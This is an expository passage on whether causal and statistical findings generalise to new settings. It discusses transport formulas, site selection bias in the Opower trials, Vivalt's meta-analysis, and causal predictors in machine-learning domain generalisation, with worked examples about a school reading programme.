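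Imai and colleagues illustrate their formula with two studies of breast cancer, which compared removal of the breast with removal of the tumour followed by radiation. In a trial at the US National Institutes of Health, researchers randomly assigned 237 women to one of the two treatments. The women had to agree to random assignment and be able to travel for follow-up visits. The US General Accounting Office instead used the records of about 5,000 patients, who included nearly all the women diagnosed in five states and four metropolitan areas. These patients were far more typical, but they and their doctors had chosen the treatment, and nobody could be certain that the analysis had adjusted for every reason behind the choice.

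The trials had found similar survival rates for the two treatments, and the Accounting Office found that this held in the broader population. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either source alone. The trials could be wrong about women in general because their patients were unusual, and the Accounting Office's analysis of records could be wrong because of confounding. For both to be wrong and still agree, two unrelated errors would have to be about the same size, so it is more likely that both errors were small.

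### Target validity

Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Target Validity and the Hierarchy of Study Designs*, propose judging studies by target bias, the total difference between the true effect in the population of interest and the estimate. An estimate has target validity if this difference is zero, which even perfect internal validity doesn't guarantee. Reiss would go further and give up most talk of internal and external validity, because he thinks it encourages bad reasoning about evidence. He would have researchers ask directly what the evidence shows about the target.

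One way to compare the two sources of error is to work out what a study would show without any assumptions. *Using Bounds to Compare the Strength of Exchangeability Assumptions* (Breskin, Westreich and colleagues, 2019) does this for randomised and observational studies, with and without random selection from the target population. The result is a range of possible effects instead of a single number.

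Suppose B has 10,000 pupils. Before any study, the programme's effect on the share who read adequately could lie anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, a range of 200. Now suppose that half the pupils take the programme and the researchers record how everyone reads. They then know one of each pupil's two possible outcomes, with or without the programme, which cuts the range to 100. A trial with 1,000 volunteers from B would reveal both average outcomes for those 1,000 but neither for the other 9,000, so the range would still be 180 (0.9 × 200). A trial in A would leave the range at 200.

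In practice, people do make assumptions. It may be reasonable to assume that volunteers respond to a reading programme much as other pupils do, and less reasonable to assume that keen head teachers make no difference. If so, the trial is the better study, but its advantage comes from the assumption about volunteers, which randomisation does not justify. Social scientists tend not to discuss such assumptions at length. Findley and colleagues examined more than 1,000 articles from 12 journals and found that roughly 65 per cent at least alluded to external validity, but very few had a section about it.

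### Accuracy by luck

The table gives four studies that officials in B might use. The true effect of the programme on reading in B is still 10 points.

| Study | True effect where the study took place | Measurement error | Confounding | Estimate | Error as a forecast for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect trial in A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −6 |
| Trial in A with the drilled test | 4 | +2 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
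| Confounded comparison in B | 10 | 0 | +3 | 13 | +3 |
| Confounded comparison in A | 4 | 0 | +6 | 10 | 0 |

The confounded comparison in A gives the best forecast for B, and the perfect trial gives the worst. Confounding inflates the comparison's estimate by 6 points, which happens to be how much larger the effect is in B than in A. If A's researchers corrected for the keen head teachers, their estimate would drop to 4 and B's officials would have a worse forecast. A forecast for a new setting can therefore be exactly right even though the causal inference behind it is unsound. The comparison even has target validity as Westreich and colleagues define it.

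But an official who relied on it would have no good reason to believe the figure of 10. The head teachers in A would have added their 6 points whatever the programme's effect in B, so the comparison would have given 10 even if the true effect there had been zero.

The perfect trial would also have given 4 regardless of what happens in B, but the effects in A and B have causes in common, since children of the same age would be learning from the same lessons. If the lessons are good, the effect is likely to be larger in both places. This gives the officials some reason to expect an accurate trial in A to be informative about B, although here it misleads them. They have no such reason to expect the enthusiasm of A's head teachers to match the difference between the districts.

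So a forecast can be true, and can even be supported, without internal validity. The officials need some reason to think that the total error is small, or at least to know roughly how big it is. A match between A's estimate and B's result gives them no such reason if nobody could have predicted or explained it. A sound causal inference provides part of the reason, but they might find one elsewhere. If they knew from other programmes that keen head teachers add between 5 and 7 points, they could subtract this from A's 10 and conclude that the true effect in A is between 3 and 5. They would then learn almost as much from the confounded comparison as from the trial. Or if A's rough comparisons had come within a point of B's eventual results for each of the last ten programmes, the officials would have decent evidence for trusting the eleventh, even if nobody could explain why the comparisons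 worked so well.

### Local estimates against experiments from elsewhere

Officials usually have to choose which kind of evidence to use before they know any of the numbers in the table. *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) examines which kind serves them better on average, using several policies that development economists study, including microcredit (small loans to poor people), migration and education. It judges the evidence by its mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between the estimates and the true effects. Non-experimental estimates from the same context had a lower error than experimental estimates from a different one.

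Their title is apt, because the result depends on how much effects vary from place to place. Suppose the true effects in different districts are independent of one another and have a standard deviation of σ points. If officials forecast the effect in their own district from one perfect trial in another, then on average

squared error = 2σ²

If they use a local comparison with an average confounding bias of *m* points, and the bias has a standard deviation of *s*, then on average

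squared error = *m*² + *s*²

With *m* = 3 and *s* = 2, the local comparison has an average squared error of 13. The distant trial's error is 2 if effects hardly vary (σ = 1) and 50 if they vary a lot (σ = 5). The two errors are equal when σ is about 2.5. If the officials knew that such local comparisons overstate effects by 3 points on average, they could subtract 3 from the estimate and reduce its average squared error from 13 to 4.

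People who favour the distant trial sometimes reply that the local comparison is biased and the trial isn't. Pritchett and Sandefur (2014), in *Context Matters for Size*, examine what this reply implies. A non-experimental estimate is the sum of a causal effect and a bias. In the reading example, the rough comparisons give 10 in A and 13 in B, while the trial in A gives 4. Anyone who says that the effect in B must also be 4 is therefore saying that the bias, which is 6 points in A, is 9 in B. That may be true, but it is a definite claim about schools in B, and the trial in A provides no evidence for it. Sandefur made the point with a parable in a blog post for the Center for Global Development. An expert tells a government minister that school vouchers raised results in Colombia by about 0.2 standard deviations, and dismisses the minister's knowledge of exam results in her own country as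 anecdotes and correlations.

Distant experiments can be more informative when there are several of them. A post from the International Growth Centre, an economic research organisation, points out that external validity becomes an empirical question once there are enough replications, because researchers can test how well the results at some sites predict the results at others. Researchers who know which local conditions matter can also adjust for them. By the formulas, when σ = 3, a single trial elsewhere has an average squared error of 18, compared with 13 for the local comparison. The average of ten trials in ten other districts has an error of only 9.9 (σ² × 1.1). Pritchett and Sandefur's result is therefore a better argument against relying on one famous experiment than against experiments in general.

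The result also has to generalise before B's officials can use it. Microcredit and migration differ greatly from a reading programme, and rough comparisons of schools may be more or less biased than rough comparisons of borrowers. Calculating a mean squared error also requires a trustworthy estimate of the true effect in each place, which would naturally come from an experiment there. Officials can therefore learn how far to trust rough local evidence largely because researchers elsewhere have checked such evidence against sound experiments.

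## What does it take to carry a causal effect to a new setting?

A's trial gives an effect of 4 points where B would get 10, and officials in B could foresee the difference if they knew why the effects differ. Suppose the programme raises the share of pupils who read adequately by 12 points among beginners, but by only 2 among advanced pupils, who could already read simple texts when it started. Beginners make up 20 per cent of pupils in A and 80 per cent in B. The average effect is then 4 points in A (0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2) and 10 in B (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2). If A's trial reports the two effects separately, officials in B only need to find out what share of their pupils are beginners to predict the 10-point effect.

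### Diagrams and the transport formula

Demographers have reweighted figures in this way for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, work out when it is justified. They complain that writers on external validity mostly list "threats", meaning things that might go wrong, and seldom state the assumptions under which a result carries over. They argue that writers prefer citing threats because it makes them look prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites criticism.

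Their method starts from a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the reading example, the programme and a pupil's initial level each have an arrow to later reading. To compare two settings, researchers add a square marked *S*, with an arrow to every variable whose causes might work differently in the two places. Here *S* has an arrow to initial level, because something about B gives it more beginners.

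Researchers make their strong claims by leaving arrows out. If they draw no arrow from *S* to later reading, they assume that a beginner in B would respond to the programme just as a beginner in A does. A researcher who knew nothing about B would have to draw an arrow from *S* to every other variable, and could not then use A's trial to learn anything about B.

If initial level is the only relevant difference, the result for B follows from what Pearl and Bareinboim call a transport formula:

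P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ*z* P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*)

P stands for probabilities in the study setting and P\* for probabilities in the target. The treatment is *x*, the outcome is *y*, and *z* is a characteristic such as initial level. do(*x*) means that someone sets the treatment to *x*, as in an experiment, instead of observing who happens to take it. Σ*z* means summing over all values of *z*. The first factor on the right comes from the trial in A, and the second from a survey in B.

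Suppose that 20 per cent of beginners and 45 per cent of advanced pupils end up reading adequately without the programme, and that 32 and 47 per cent do with it. Under the formula, the share in B would be 35 per cent with the programme (0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 47) and 25 per cent without it (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 45), a difference of 10 points.

The formula holds under three conditions. First, once the treatment is set and *z* is known, the outcome must not depend on which setting a person is in. (Pearl and Bareinboim call a characteristic that achieves this "S-admissible".) Second, the researchers must have measured *z* before the treatment could affect it. Third, the trial must have included people with every value of *z* found in the target, since a trial without beginners provides no estimate for beginners. Some differences between settings don't matter. For example, if B's schools would be quicker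 to sign up, an arrow runs from *S* to the treatment, but random assignment in A has already made the reasons for signing up irrelevant.

The condition about timing is easy to violate. Suppose *z* is how much pupils practise at home, and the programme makes them practise more. The weights should then come from how much B's pupils would practise under the programme, P\*(*z* | do(*x*)), so a survey of how much they practise now would give the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a similar problem in medicine, where researchers use a marker such as cholesterol to predict a drug's effect on heart disease. If nothing confounds the drug and the marker, researchers can get the weights by observing patients in the target population who already take the drug.

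More complicated diagrams need more complicated formulas, which researchers can derive with Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(*x*). *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that a causal effect is transportable if and only if the rules can reduce it to terms that researchers can estimate from the trial and from observations in the target. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) addresses how to decide this for any diagram.

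If the rules fail to give a formula for carrying the effect over, none can be derived from that diagram without further assumptions, such as that the programme has the same effect on everyone. Those assumptions might still help. This guarantee holds only if the diagram is correct, and Pearl and Bareinboim say that their method relies on analysts knowing, at least qualitatively, where the two populations may differ. Findley and colleagues doubt that anyone can account for external validity completely, partly because nobody can verify a claim about the future at the time of the study.

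### When the new setting's own data are enough

A's trial is unnecessary if researchers can work out the effect from observations in the target alone. Pearl and Bareinboim call such an effect "trivially transportable."

Suppose half of B's pupils already take the programme. Schools gave it mainly to beginners, who make up 90 per cent of the pupils taking it and 70 per cent of the rest. The two groups are otherwise alike. The share who read adequately is 33.5 per cent with the programme (0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 47) and 27.5 per cent without it (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 45). This raw gap of 6 points understates the effect because the programme's pupils started out weaker. If the officials compare beginners with beginners and advanced pupils with advanced pupils, they find gaps of 12 and 2 points. Weighting these gaps by the shares of beginners and advanced pupils in B gives an average effect of 10 points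 (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2).

This calculation uses no figures from A, so the answer for B would be just as well supported if A's trial had been botched or never run. The answer relies instead on the assumption that B's schools chose pupils by level and by nothing else that affects reading.

### How errors travel

When officials do rely on A's study, its errors carry over to their estimate for B. Suppose A ran a confounded comparison instead of a trial, and keen head teachers inflated the estimate by 3 points at each level. The researchers would report 15 points for beginners and 5 for advanced pupils. The formula would then give 13 for B (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5), which is 3 points too high even though the officials adjusted perfectly for the difference between the districts.

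An error can also grow when an estimate is carried to a new setting. If the head teachers' keenness had helped only the beginners, it would have inflated A's overall estimate by 0.6 points (0.2 × 3), which A's researchers might reasonably ignore. The same error would inflate the forecast for B by 2.4 points (0.8 × 3).

Measurement error behaves differently. Suppose district A runs a proper trial, but both districts record pupils' initial level with a quick test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. The test misses a fifth of the beginners and misclassifies a fifth of the advanced pupils as beginners.

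In A, the records list 32 per cent of pupils as beginners, made up of 16 per cent who are real beginners (0.8 × 20) and 16 per cent who are advanced (0.2 × 80). The average effect for these pupils is 7 points, halfway between 12 and 2. The other 68 per cent include 4 per cent who are real beginners and 64 per cent who are advanced, and their average effect is about 2.6 points ((4 × 12 + 64 × 2) / 68). In B, the records list 68 per cent as beginners (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20).

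| Level according to the records | Share of A's pupils | Effect found in A | Share of B's pupils | True effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 32% | 7 points | 68% | 11.4 points |
| Advanced | 68% | 2.6 points | 32% | 7 points |

The forecast for B is about 5.6 points (0.68 × 7 + 0.32 × 2.6), just over half the true 10. Nothing in A would have revealed this error, because the same two effects average exactly 4 with A's own weights, which is the correct estimate for A. The bad records cause an error only when someone applies the estimate elsewhere.

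The last column of the table shows why the forecast fails. The quick test is equally accurate in both districts, but B has many more beginners, so 94 per cent of the pupils the test lists as beginners there really are beginners, compared with half in A.

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the same problem with an invented trial in Los Angeles and an attempt to apply its results in New York. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but neither study records it. Both record language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't itself affect the response. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn the language sooner, proficiency differs between the cities but the treatment effect doesn't, so reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the effect may well differ, and people with the same proficiency in the two cities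 may be of different ages. The recorded data are compatible with either explanation, so researchers have to know why proficiency differs before they can choose a formula.

Researchers can correct the reading forecast in the same way as the misclassification of head teachers, if they know the test's error rates. B's true share of beginners is (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 80 per cent. A's two recorded effects are known mixtures of the two true effects, so the researchers can solve for the true ones, which are 12 and 2.

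### The extrapolator's circle

The formula requires little information from B, but the officials also have to assume that B's beginners would respond as A's do. The obvious way to check is to try the programme on beginners in B, but then the officials wouldn't need A's results. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle, in which knowing that the target is similar enough may require already knowing the effect there.

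Extrapolation would be easy if populations were perfectly homogeneous, but they almost certainly aren't, as Steel notes in a passage quoted by Trott in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. An answer to the circle therefore has to allow for differences between populations. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolating from animals to humans, requires any such answer to explain both how an extrapolation can be justified despite causally relevant differences and how someone with only limited information about the target can establish that a model is suitable.

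Steel proposes comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the model, then compare model and target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. They can often skip the early steps, since any difference there that mattered would show up later in the process. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice. Nobody can run the experiment on people, but the rodents differ mainly in how well their livers neutralise the poison, and toxicologists can study that step in human liver tissue. They find that human tissue resembles the rat's more than the mouse's, and so learn something about people without first knowing how much cancer the poison causes in them.

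This is harder for a reading programme. Human livers already exist and can be studied, but a district that hasn't started the programme has no later steps to inspect. The officials in B could learn something from a short pilot that checks whether pupils recognise more words after a month, but the closer the step they check is to reading itself, the more the pilot becomes the trial they hoped to avoid. The programme may also work by more than one route. If its lessons replace science in A but story time in B, the officials could find that word recognition improves equally in both districts and still get the overall effect wrong. Even a close match between mechanisms mostly supports a claim about the kind of effect, not its size. That may be enough for a regulator who only needs to know whether a poison causes cancer in people, but the officials need to know whether to expect a gain of 4 points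 or 10.

Nancy Cartwright thinks social programmes work only under supporting conditions, just as a struck match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen. A trial shows that a programme worked for some people in one place, where those conditions were present. Predicting that it will work elsewhere requires knowing what the conditions are and whether the new place has them. In a standard example, a large experiment in Tennessee found that children learned more in small classes, and California then hurriedly cut class sizes across the state. It didn't have enough qualified teachers or spare classrooms, and the gains were disappointing.

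Supporting conditions enter the transport formula as values of *z*. Suppose the programme works only where teachers have a free hour each week to prepare, where it adds 10 points at either level. If 40 per cent of A's pupils have such a teacher and all of B's do, the average effects are again 4 points in A and 10 in B.

This shows the main weakness of the approach. The explanation based on free hours and the one based on beginners fit A's average of 4 equally well, but they predict different effects elsewhere. In a third district where half the pupils are beginners and every teacher has a free hour, the first predicts 10 points and the second 7. A's researchers could tell the two apart if they had thought to record both characteristics. A randomised trial doesn't produce a list of the conditions it relied on, so people have to draw one up from theory and local knowledge, and they can't be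 sure it is complete.

The circle is vicious only if everything the officials would need to know about B is as hard to discover as the effect itself. Counting beginners and asking teachers whether they have a free hour are both much easier than running a trial. The assumption that nothing else matters is harder to check, but the officials can look at places where the programme has already run. If the effects were close to 12 and 2 in each of ten other districts, they would have some reason to expect the same in theirs.

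### How much effects vary from place to place

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) tested this kind of reasoning on an unusually favourable case. The American company Opower sends households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, it had sent them in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. The letters were much the same everywhere, people received them unless they opted out, and the trials measured electricity use from meters.

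Even so, the reduction in electricity use over the first year ranged from 0.50 to 2.63 per cent, with an average of 1.31. The standard deviation across sites was 0.45 percentage points, while the average standard error was only 0.18, so chance can't account for most of the variation.

Allcott then took detailed data on 508,000 households from the first ten sites and forecast the average effect in the next 101. The forecasts adjusted for household characteristics that predicted a larger effect, such as electric heating or a swimming pool. The true average in the later sites was 1.26 per cent. One method of adjustment overestimated it by 0.41 percentage points and the other by 0.66, about half the true effect. The second method did worse largely because it adjusted for electric heating being more common in the later sites, which should have made their effects larger. Across individual sites,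 the forecasts were uncorrelated with the results.

The early sites were not typical. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who could save the most. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later, and their letters had smaller effects, perhaps because their customers trust them less. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, an arrow ran from *S* to electricity use, and adjusting for household characteristics did not remove it.

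Ten successful replications can mislead if the places that volunteer first are those where a programme works best. Allcott calls this site selection bias. Choosing sites at random would avoid it because the differences between sites would average out. An official who relies on a single trial from elsewhere has to make the much stronger assumption that the effect is the same in both places after adjusting for known differences.

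In Allcott's Opower data, however, trial results from other sites predicted a site's effect with a lower mean squared error than non-experimental estimates from the site itself. Pritchett and Sandefur found the opposite for the development policies they studied. Which kind of evidence predicts better depends on how much effects vary between places. Opower's letters had a modest effect in the same direction at every site, so a rough comparison of local electricity bills, which also change with the weather, could easily be further from the true effect than the result of a trial in another state.

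Effects vary much more in development economics. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, assembled 635 evaluations of 20 types of programme, from school meals to microfinance, of which 474 were randomised trials. She asked how well the result of one study can be predicted from other studies of the same type of programme and the same outcome. Someone using those results alone would get the sign right 67 per cent of the time in the median case, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The typical error was 2.15 times the average effect, so if a programme adds 4 points on average, forecasts for new places would typically miss by more than 8.

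These figures come from slides for a talk, and the published article differs somewhat. Collins reports in *Generalisability* that the article puts the chance of getting the sign right at 61 per cent.

Vivalt's method relies on separating true variation between studies from chance variation within them. She argues that the variance of the true effects, τ², is the right basis for judging how well a result generalises. Suppose a programme's true effects follow a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 4 points. The programme does harm in about 2 per cent of places if τ is 2, and in about 16 per cent if τ is 4. Larger samples in each study don't change these percentages. In Vivalt's data, chance accounted for only 9 per cent of the observed variation.

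The medians hide large differences between programmes. Predictions of the sign were correct at least 90 per cent of the time for bed nets against malaria, cash payments conditional on school enrolment and text-message reminders to attend. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, they were only slightly better than a coin toss. Programmes run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for sample size (Vivalt 2020). This gives district B a reason to ask who taught the lessons in A's trial.

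*Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, a forum post, reports that the economist Rachel Glennerster thinks generalisability is much less of a problem than Vivalt does and isn't convinced by how Vivalt measures it. One reason for caution about Vivalt's headline figures is that they apply to a forecaster who knows only the type of programme and which outcome is measured. The officials in B know more, and the 2020 article finds that accounting for study characteristics appreciably reduces the variation. But Allcott's forecasts used a great deal of such information and still failed.

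### A measure must mean the same thing in both places

Some of the variation between sites may come from the measures. Vivalt could compare studies only if they reported a common outcome, and 277 papers remained after she required at least two papers for each pairing of programme and outcome.

Two studies may also use the same test without measuring the same thing. With the error rates used earlier, the reading test measures A's true effect of 4 points as 2.8. Suppose B's pupils have rarely seen a multiple-choice question, so half of the adequate readers fail, and a fifth of the others pass by guessing. The test then captures 30 per cent of the true effect in B (0.5 + 0.8 − 1), so 10 points appear as 3. Comparing the effects on pass rates would suggest a successful replication, although the true effect is two and a half times as large in B. With other error rates, equal effects could look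 different.

This test lacks what psychometricians call measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same ability are equally likely to get any given score, whichever group they belong to. A reading test can be valid within each district, in the sense that better readers score higher, and still lack invariance across districts.

The characteristics used for reweighting must also be measured the same way in both settings. Suppose pupils count as beginners in A if they read fewer than 20 words a minute, but in B if they read fewer than 40. By B's rule 80 per cent of its pupils are beginners, but by A's rule only half are. If the officials multiplied A's effect for beginners by 80 per cent instead of half, they would forecast 10 points when the true effect was 7.

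Even with perfect measures, whether an effect is "the same" in two places can depend on the scale. Suppose 10 per cent of B's beginners would read adequately without the programme. In A the programme raised that share from 20 to 32 per cent, which is a gain of 12 points or a factor of 1.6. B's share will rise to 22 per cent if the difference carries over, but to 16 per cent if the ratio does. The transport formula needs no choice of scale because it assumes that outcomes at each level are the same in both districts, both with *and* without the programme. Here they differ without it. Allcott's version requires only that the effects be the same, so someone has to choose the scale. Allcott chose percentages of electricity use because effects in kilowatt-hours varied 57 per cent more across the 111 sites, relative to their average, than effects in percentages did.

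Treatments with the same name can also differ between settings. Allcott notes that "job training" takes different forms at different sites, so two trials of it may test different treatments.

The officials in B can check the reading test by having teachers listen to a sample of local pupils read and comparing the teachers' judgments with the test scores. If they skip this check because the test worked well in A, they are extrapolating the test's validity from A to B. Whether a measure remains valid in a new place is therefore a question of external validity, though the officials may be able to answer it roughly in an afternoon with a few dozen pupils.

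## Can findings that are not causal generalise?

Findings that aren't about effects, such as survey percentages, predictions and scores on AI benchmarks, can generalise without a causal inference. But anyone who applies one beyond the population that the researchers sampled usually has to assume that whatever produced it works the same way in the new population.

### Percentages

The textbook chapter from W. W. Norton gives the example of a claim that 39 per cent of American teenagers text while driving. Researchers interviewed about 9,000 teenage drivers and reported 39.2 per cent, with a confidence interval from 37.0 to 41.4. Internal validity is irrelevant here because the claim is not causal.

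The confidence interval doesn't account for measurement error. If a quarter of the teenagers who text at the wheel deny it, and nobody else claims to do it, the true share is 52 per cent (39 / 0.75) rather than the reported 39 per cent. Interviewing 90,000 teenagers would only narrow the interval around the reported share. The chapter suggests that watching drivers is probably better than casually asking them.

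Whether a finding generalises also depends on the sample. The chapter discusses a Gallup finding that 74 per cent of the world smiled yesterday. If Gallup had questioned only people who clicked on its website, the figure would not describe the world. It might not even describe the website's visitors, because those who choose to answer may be unusually cheerful.

Random sampling would justify generalising from the sample to the population it came from, even if nobody knows what causes texting or smiling. But it doesn't justify applying the 39 per cent to another country, or to the same country ten years later. That requires assuming that the influences on texting, such as traffic laws and car design, are much the same or that their differences happen to balance out. This is a fairly undemanding assumption about causes, since nobody has to know how much each one contributes.

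### Predictions

A correlation generalises when the process that produces it stays the same, even if neither variable affects the other in the way one might guess. Suppose 40 of every 100 pupils in A struggle with reading. Schools have just begun to give extra help to 90 per cent of these pupils and 10 per cent of the rest, so 42 pupils get help, and 36 of them struggle. Guessing that the helped pupils struggle and the others don't gives the right answer for 90 pupils in 100. Although the help doesn't make anyone struggle, this rule will work equally well in any district where the same share of pupils struggle and schools allocate help in the same way.

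In B, parents pay for extra help, and the parents of good readers are keener to buy it. It goes to 20 per cent of the pupils who struggle and 40 per cent of the rest. If 40 in 100 pupils struggle there too, the rule classifies only 44 of the 100 correctly (8 who struggle and get help, and 36 who don't struggle and don't get help). Officials would do better to guess that nobody struggles, which would be correct for 60 of them.

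Suppose a different rule uses how much pupils read at home, which does affect their reading, and is right about 75 pupils in 100 in both districts. An official who doesn't know how other districts allocate help might prefer this rule because it is safer. But in a third district that allocates help as A does, it would be right about 15 fewer pupils in every 100 than the other rule.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of an extreme case. A model has to classify objects whose shape determines the right answer, but whose colour agrees with the answer in 98 per cent of the training examples. In the test examples the colour agrees only 2 per cent of the time. A model trained in the standard way relied on colour, and its accuracy fell from about 99 per cent in training to 14 per cent in the test. A model that used only shape stayed near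 85 per cent in both. (Prediction and causation also come apart inside AI models, where a classifier called a probe may detect information that the model never uses.)

The simulation shows what can happen when a correlation reverses. It doesn't show how often correlations reverse in practice.

### Do causal predictors do better in new places?

Many machine-learning researchers had hoped that models that predict an outcome only from its causes would be more reliable in new settings. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They divided each dataset into groups, trained models on some and tested them on the others. In the diabetes task, for example, the groups differed by race.

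For each task, the researchers used existing studies to sort the variables. In the diabetes task, they classed education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causes, and high blood pressure as an effect. A broader set of "arguably causal" variables added those, such as obesity, where the influence might run both ways. They then trained many kinds of model on each set, chose the most accurate in the familiar groups, and tested those in the unfamiliar ones.

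Models that used every available variable were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both familiar and unfamiliar groups. Models that used the broader set of causal variables also did better than those that used the narrow set. In all five tasks that included variables the researchers regarded as effects of the outcome, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in unfamiliar groups. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables.

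Models with all the variables could be expected to predict better in two of the hospital tasks, where the narrow set contained only 5 of 7,491 variables. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causes did little more than guess the most common answer. The accuracy each model lost in the unfamiliar groups may therefore be a more useful comparison. It also favoured the models with all the variables, which lost significantly less in seven tasks. The causal models lost less in only one, where they were again guessing the most common answer.

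Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the supposed causes were often not stable. For the three datasets with the largest gaps in accuracy, they examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each variable's relationship with the outcome changed between groups. The relationship changed the most for many of the variables classed as causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many of the others. They concluded that Nastl and Hardt had either misclassified variables or lacked data on confounders.

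They also ran a simulation in which the other correlations reverse. The outcome is

*y* = *ax* + *s*(**b** · **r**) + noise

where *x* is the cause, **r** is a set of other variables, *a* and **b** are fixed weights, and *s* controls how **r** relates to the outcome. They trained models with *s* = 1. The model with all the variables did better when *s* was still 1 in the test data, and the model with only the cause did better when *s* was −1.

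One can work out where the advantage changes hands. Suppose **r** averages zero and is unrelated to *x*, and both **b** · **r** and the noise have a variance of 1. With plenty of training data, the expected squared errors in a new setting are

all variables: (1 − *s*)² + 1

cause only: *s*² + 1

With *s* = 1, using the correlations gives an error of 1 and ignoring them gives an error of 2. With *s* = −1, the errors are 5 and 2. They are equal at *s* = 0.5, so the correlations have to lose more than half their strength before ignoring them reduces the error. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal predictors do better only after a strong shift.

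The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Nastl and Hardt claimed only that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, not that the theory is wrong, and Machlanski and colleagues in effect give evidence that those assumptions didn't hold. If a careful reading of the research literature can't identify the stable causes, the advice to rely on them isn't much use to someone with an ordinary dataset. Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying single variables could explain their results, and found that it could not. But in one task, predicting whether students answer questions correctly, leaving out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause, improved accuracy in the unfamiliar group.

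*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines whether causal knowledge helps someone who also has a little data from the new setting. The paper gives the example of predicting skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms, in populations with different skin tones. One symptom depends on skin tone. If the other doesn't, a model that uses the causes and that second symptom should also carry over to a new population, and may predict better than one that uses the causes alone.

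A few labelled cases from the new population can show which model to trust, but only if the models differ enough in accuracy. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the difference in squared error has to be at least of the order of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of labelled cases from the new setting. With smaller differences, no method can reliably pick the better model. Large changes between settings tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when much has changed. (The theorem also requires enough data from the original setting and some limits on how far the two populations differ.)

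### What it takes to cope with every change

Doing well after one change in a dataset is much easier than doing well after any change that might occur. Richens and Everitt (2024) study the harder task in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. For an agent that has to make a decision, such as guessing whether a pupil struggles, they define regret as how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model becomes exact as the regret goes to zero.

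The extra help in district A shows why. Suppose an agent knows all of A's figures and learns that a district will now help every pupil. If struggling leads to help, being helped will no longer indicate whether a pupil struggles. Forty per cent will struggle, so the best guess for each pupil is that she doesn't. But if help somehow made pupils struggle, 86 per cent would now do so (36 of the 42 helped pupils in A), and the best guess would be that she does. A's figures fit both explanations, so an agent that guesses right must have more information than A's correlations, and an observer can tell from its guess whether struggling leads to help or help to struggling.

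An observer can also recover numbers in this way. Suppose the district helps everyone and, implausibly, also picks a share *q* of pupils at random and makes them struggle. The share who struggle is then *q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which passes one half when *q* reaches 1/6. An observer who sees the agent's guess switch at that point can calculate the 40 per cent. Richens and Everitt use switches like this one in their proof to reconstruct the causal model.

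*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the intuition to longer causal chains. An agent that copes with every disturbance must know how each direct cause affects its score, how other things affect those causes, and so on back along the chain.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must do well under all mixtures of "local interventions" on the environment. A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the others, for instance by setting it to a constant, and a mixture picks among such changes at random. These include changes to variables that the agent can't observe.
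- The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well without knowing anything about it.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its score. A forecaster usually satisfies this condition, but a robot that moves things around doesn't.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much the score varies but never its average.

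The agent in the theorem also knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that can cope with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones. If the agent still has some regret, weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

Richens and Everitt show that the agent has "learned a causal model" only in the sense that its decisions across all the changes contain the same information as a causal model. They don't show that the agent stores the model in any recognisable form or uses it when deciding.

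*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops the assumption that an agent's actions do not affect its environment. Its result covers cases such as a robot that uses tools and transforms products in an industrial plant. Richens and Everitt had expected such an extension, because they used the assumption mainly to simplify their proofs.

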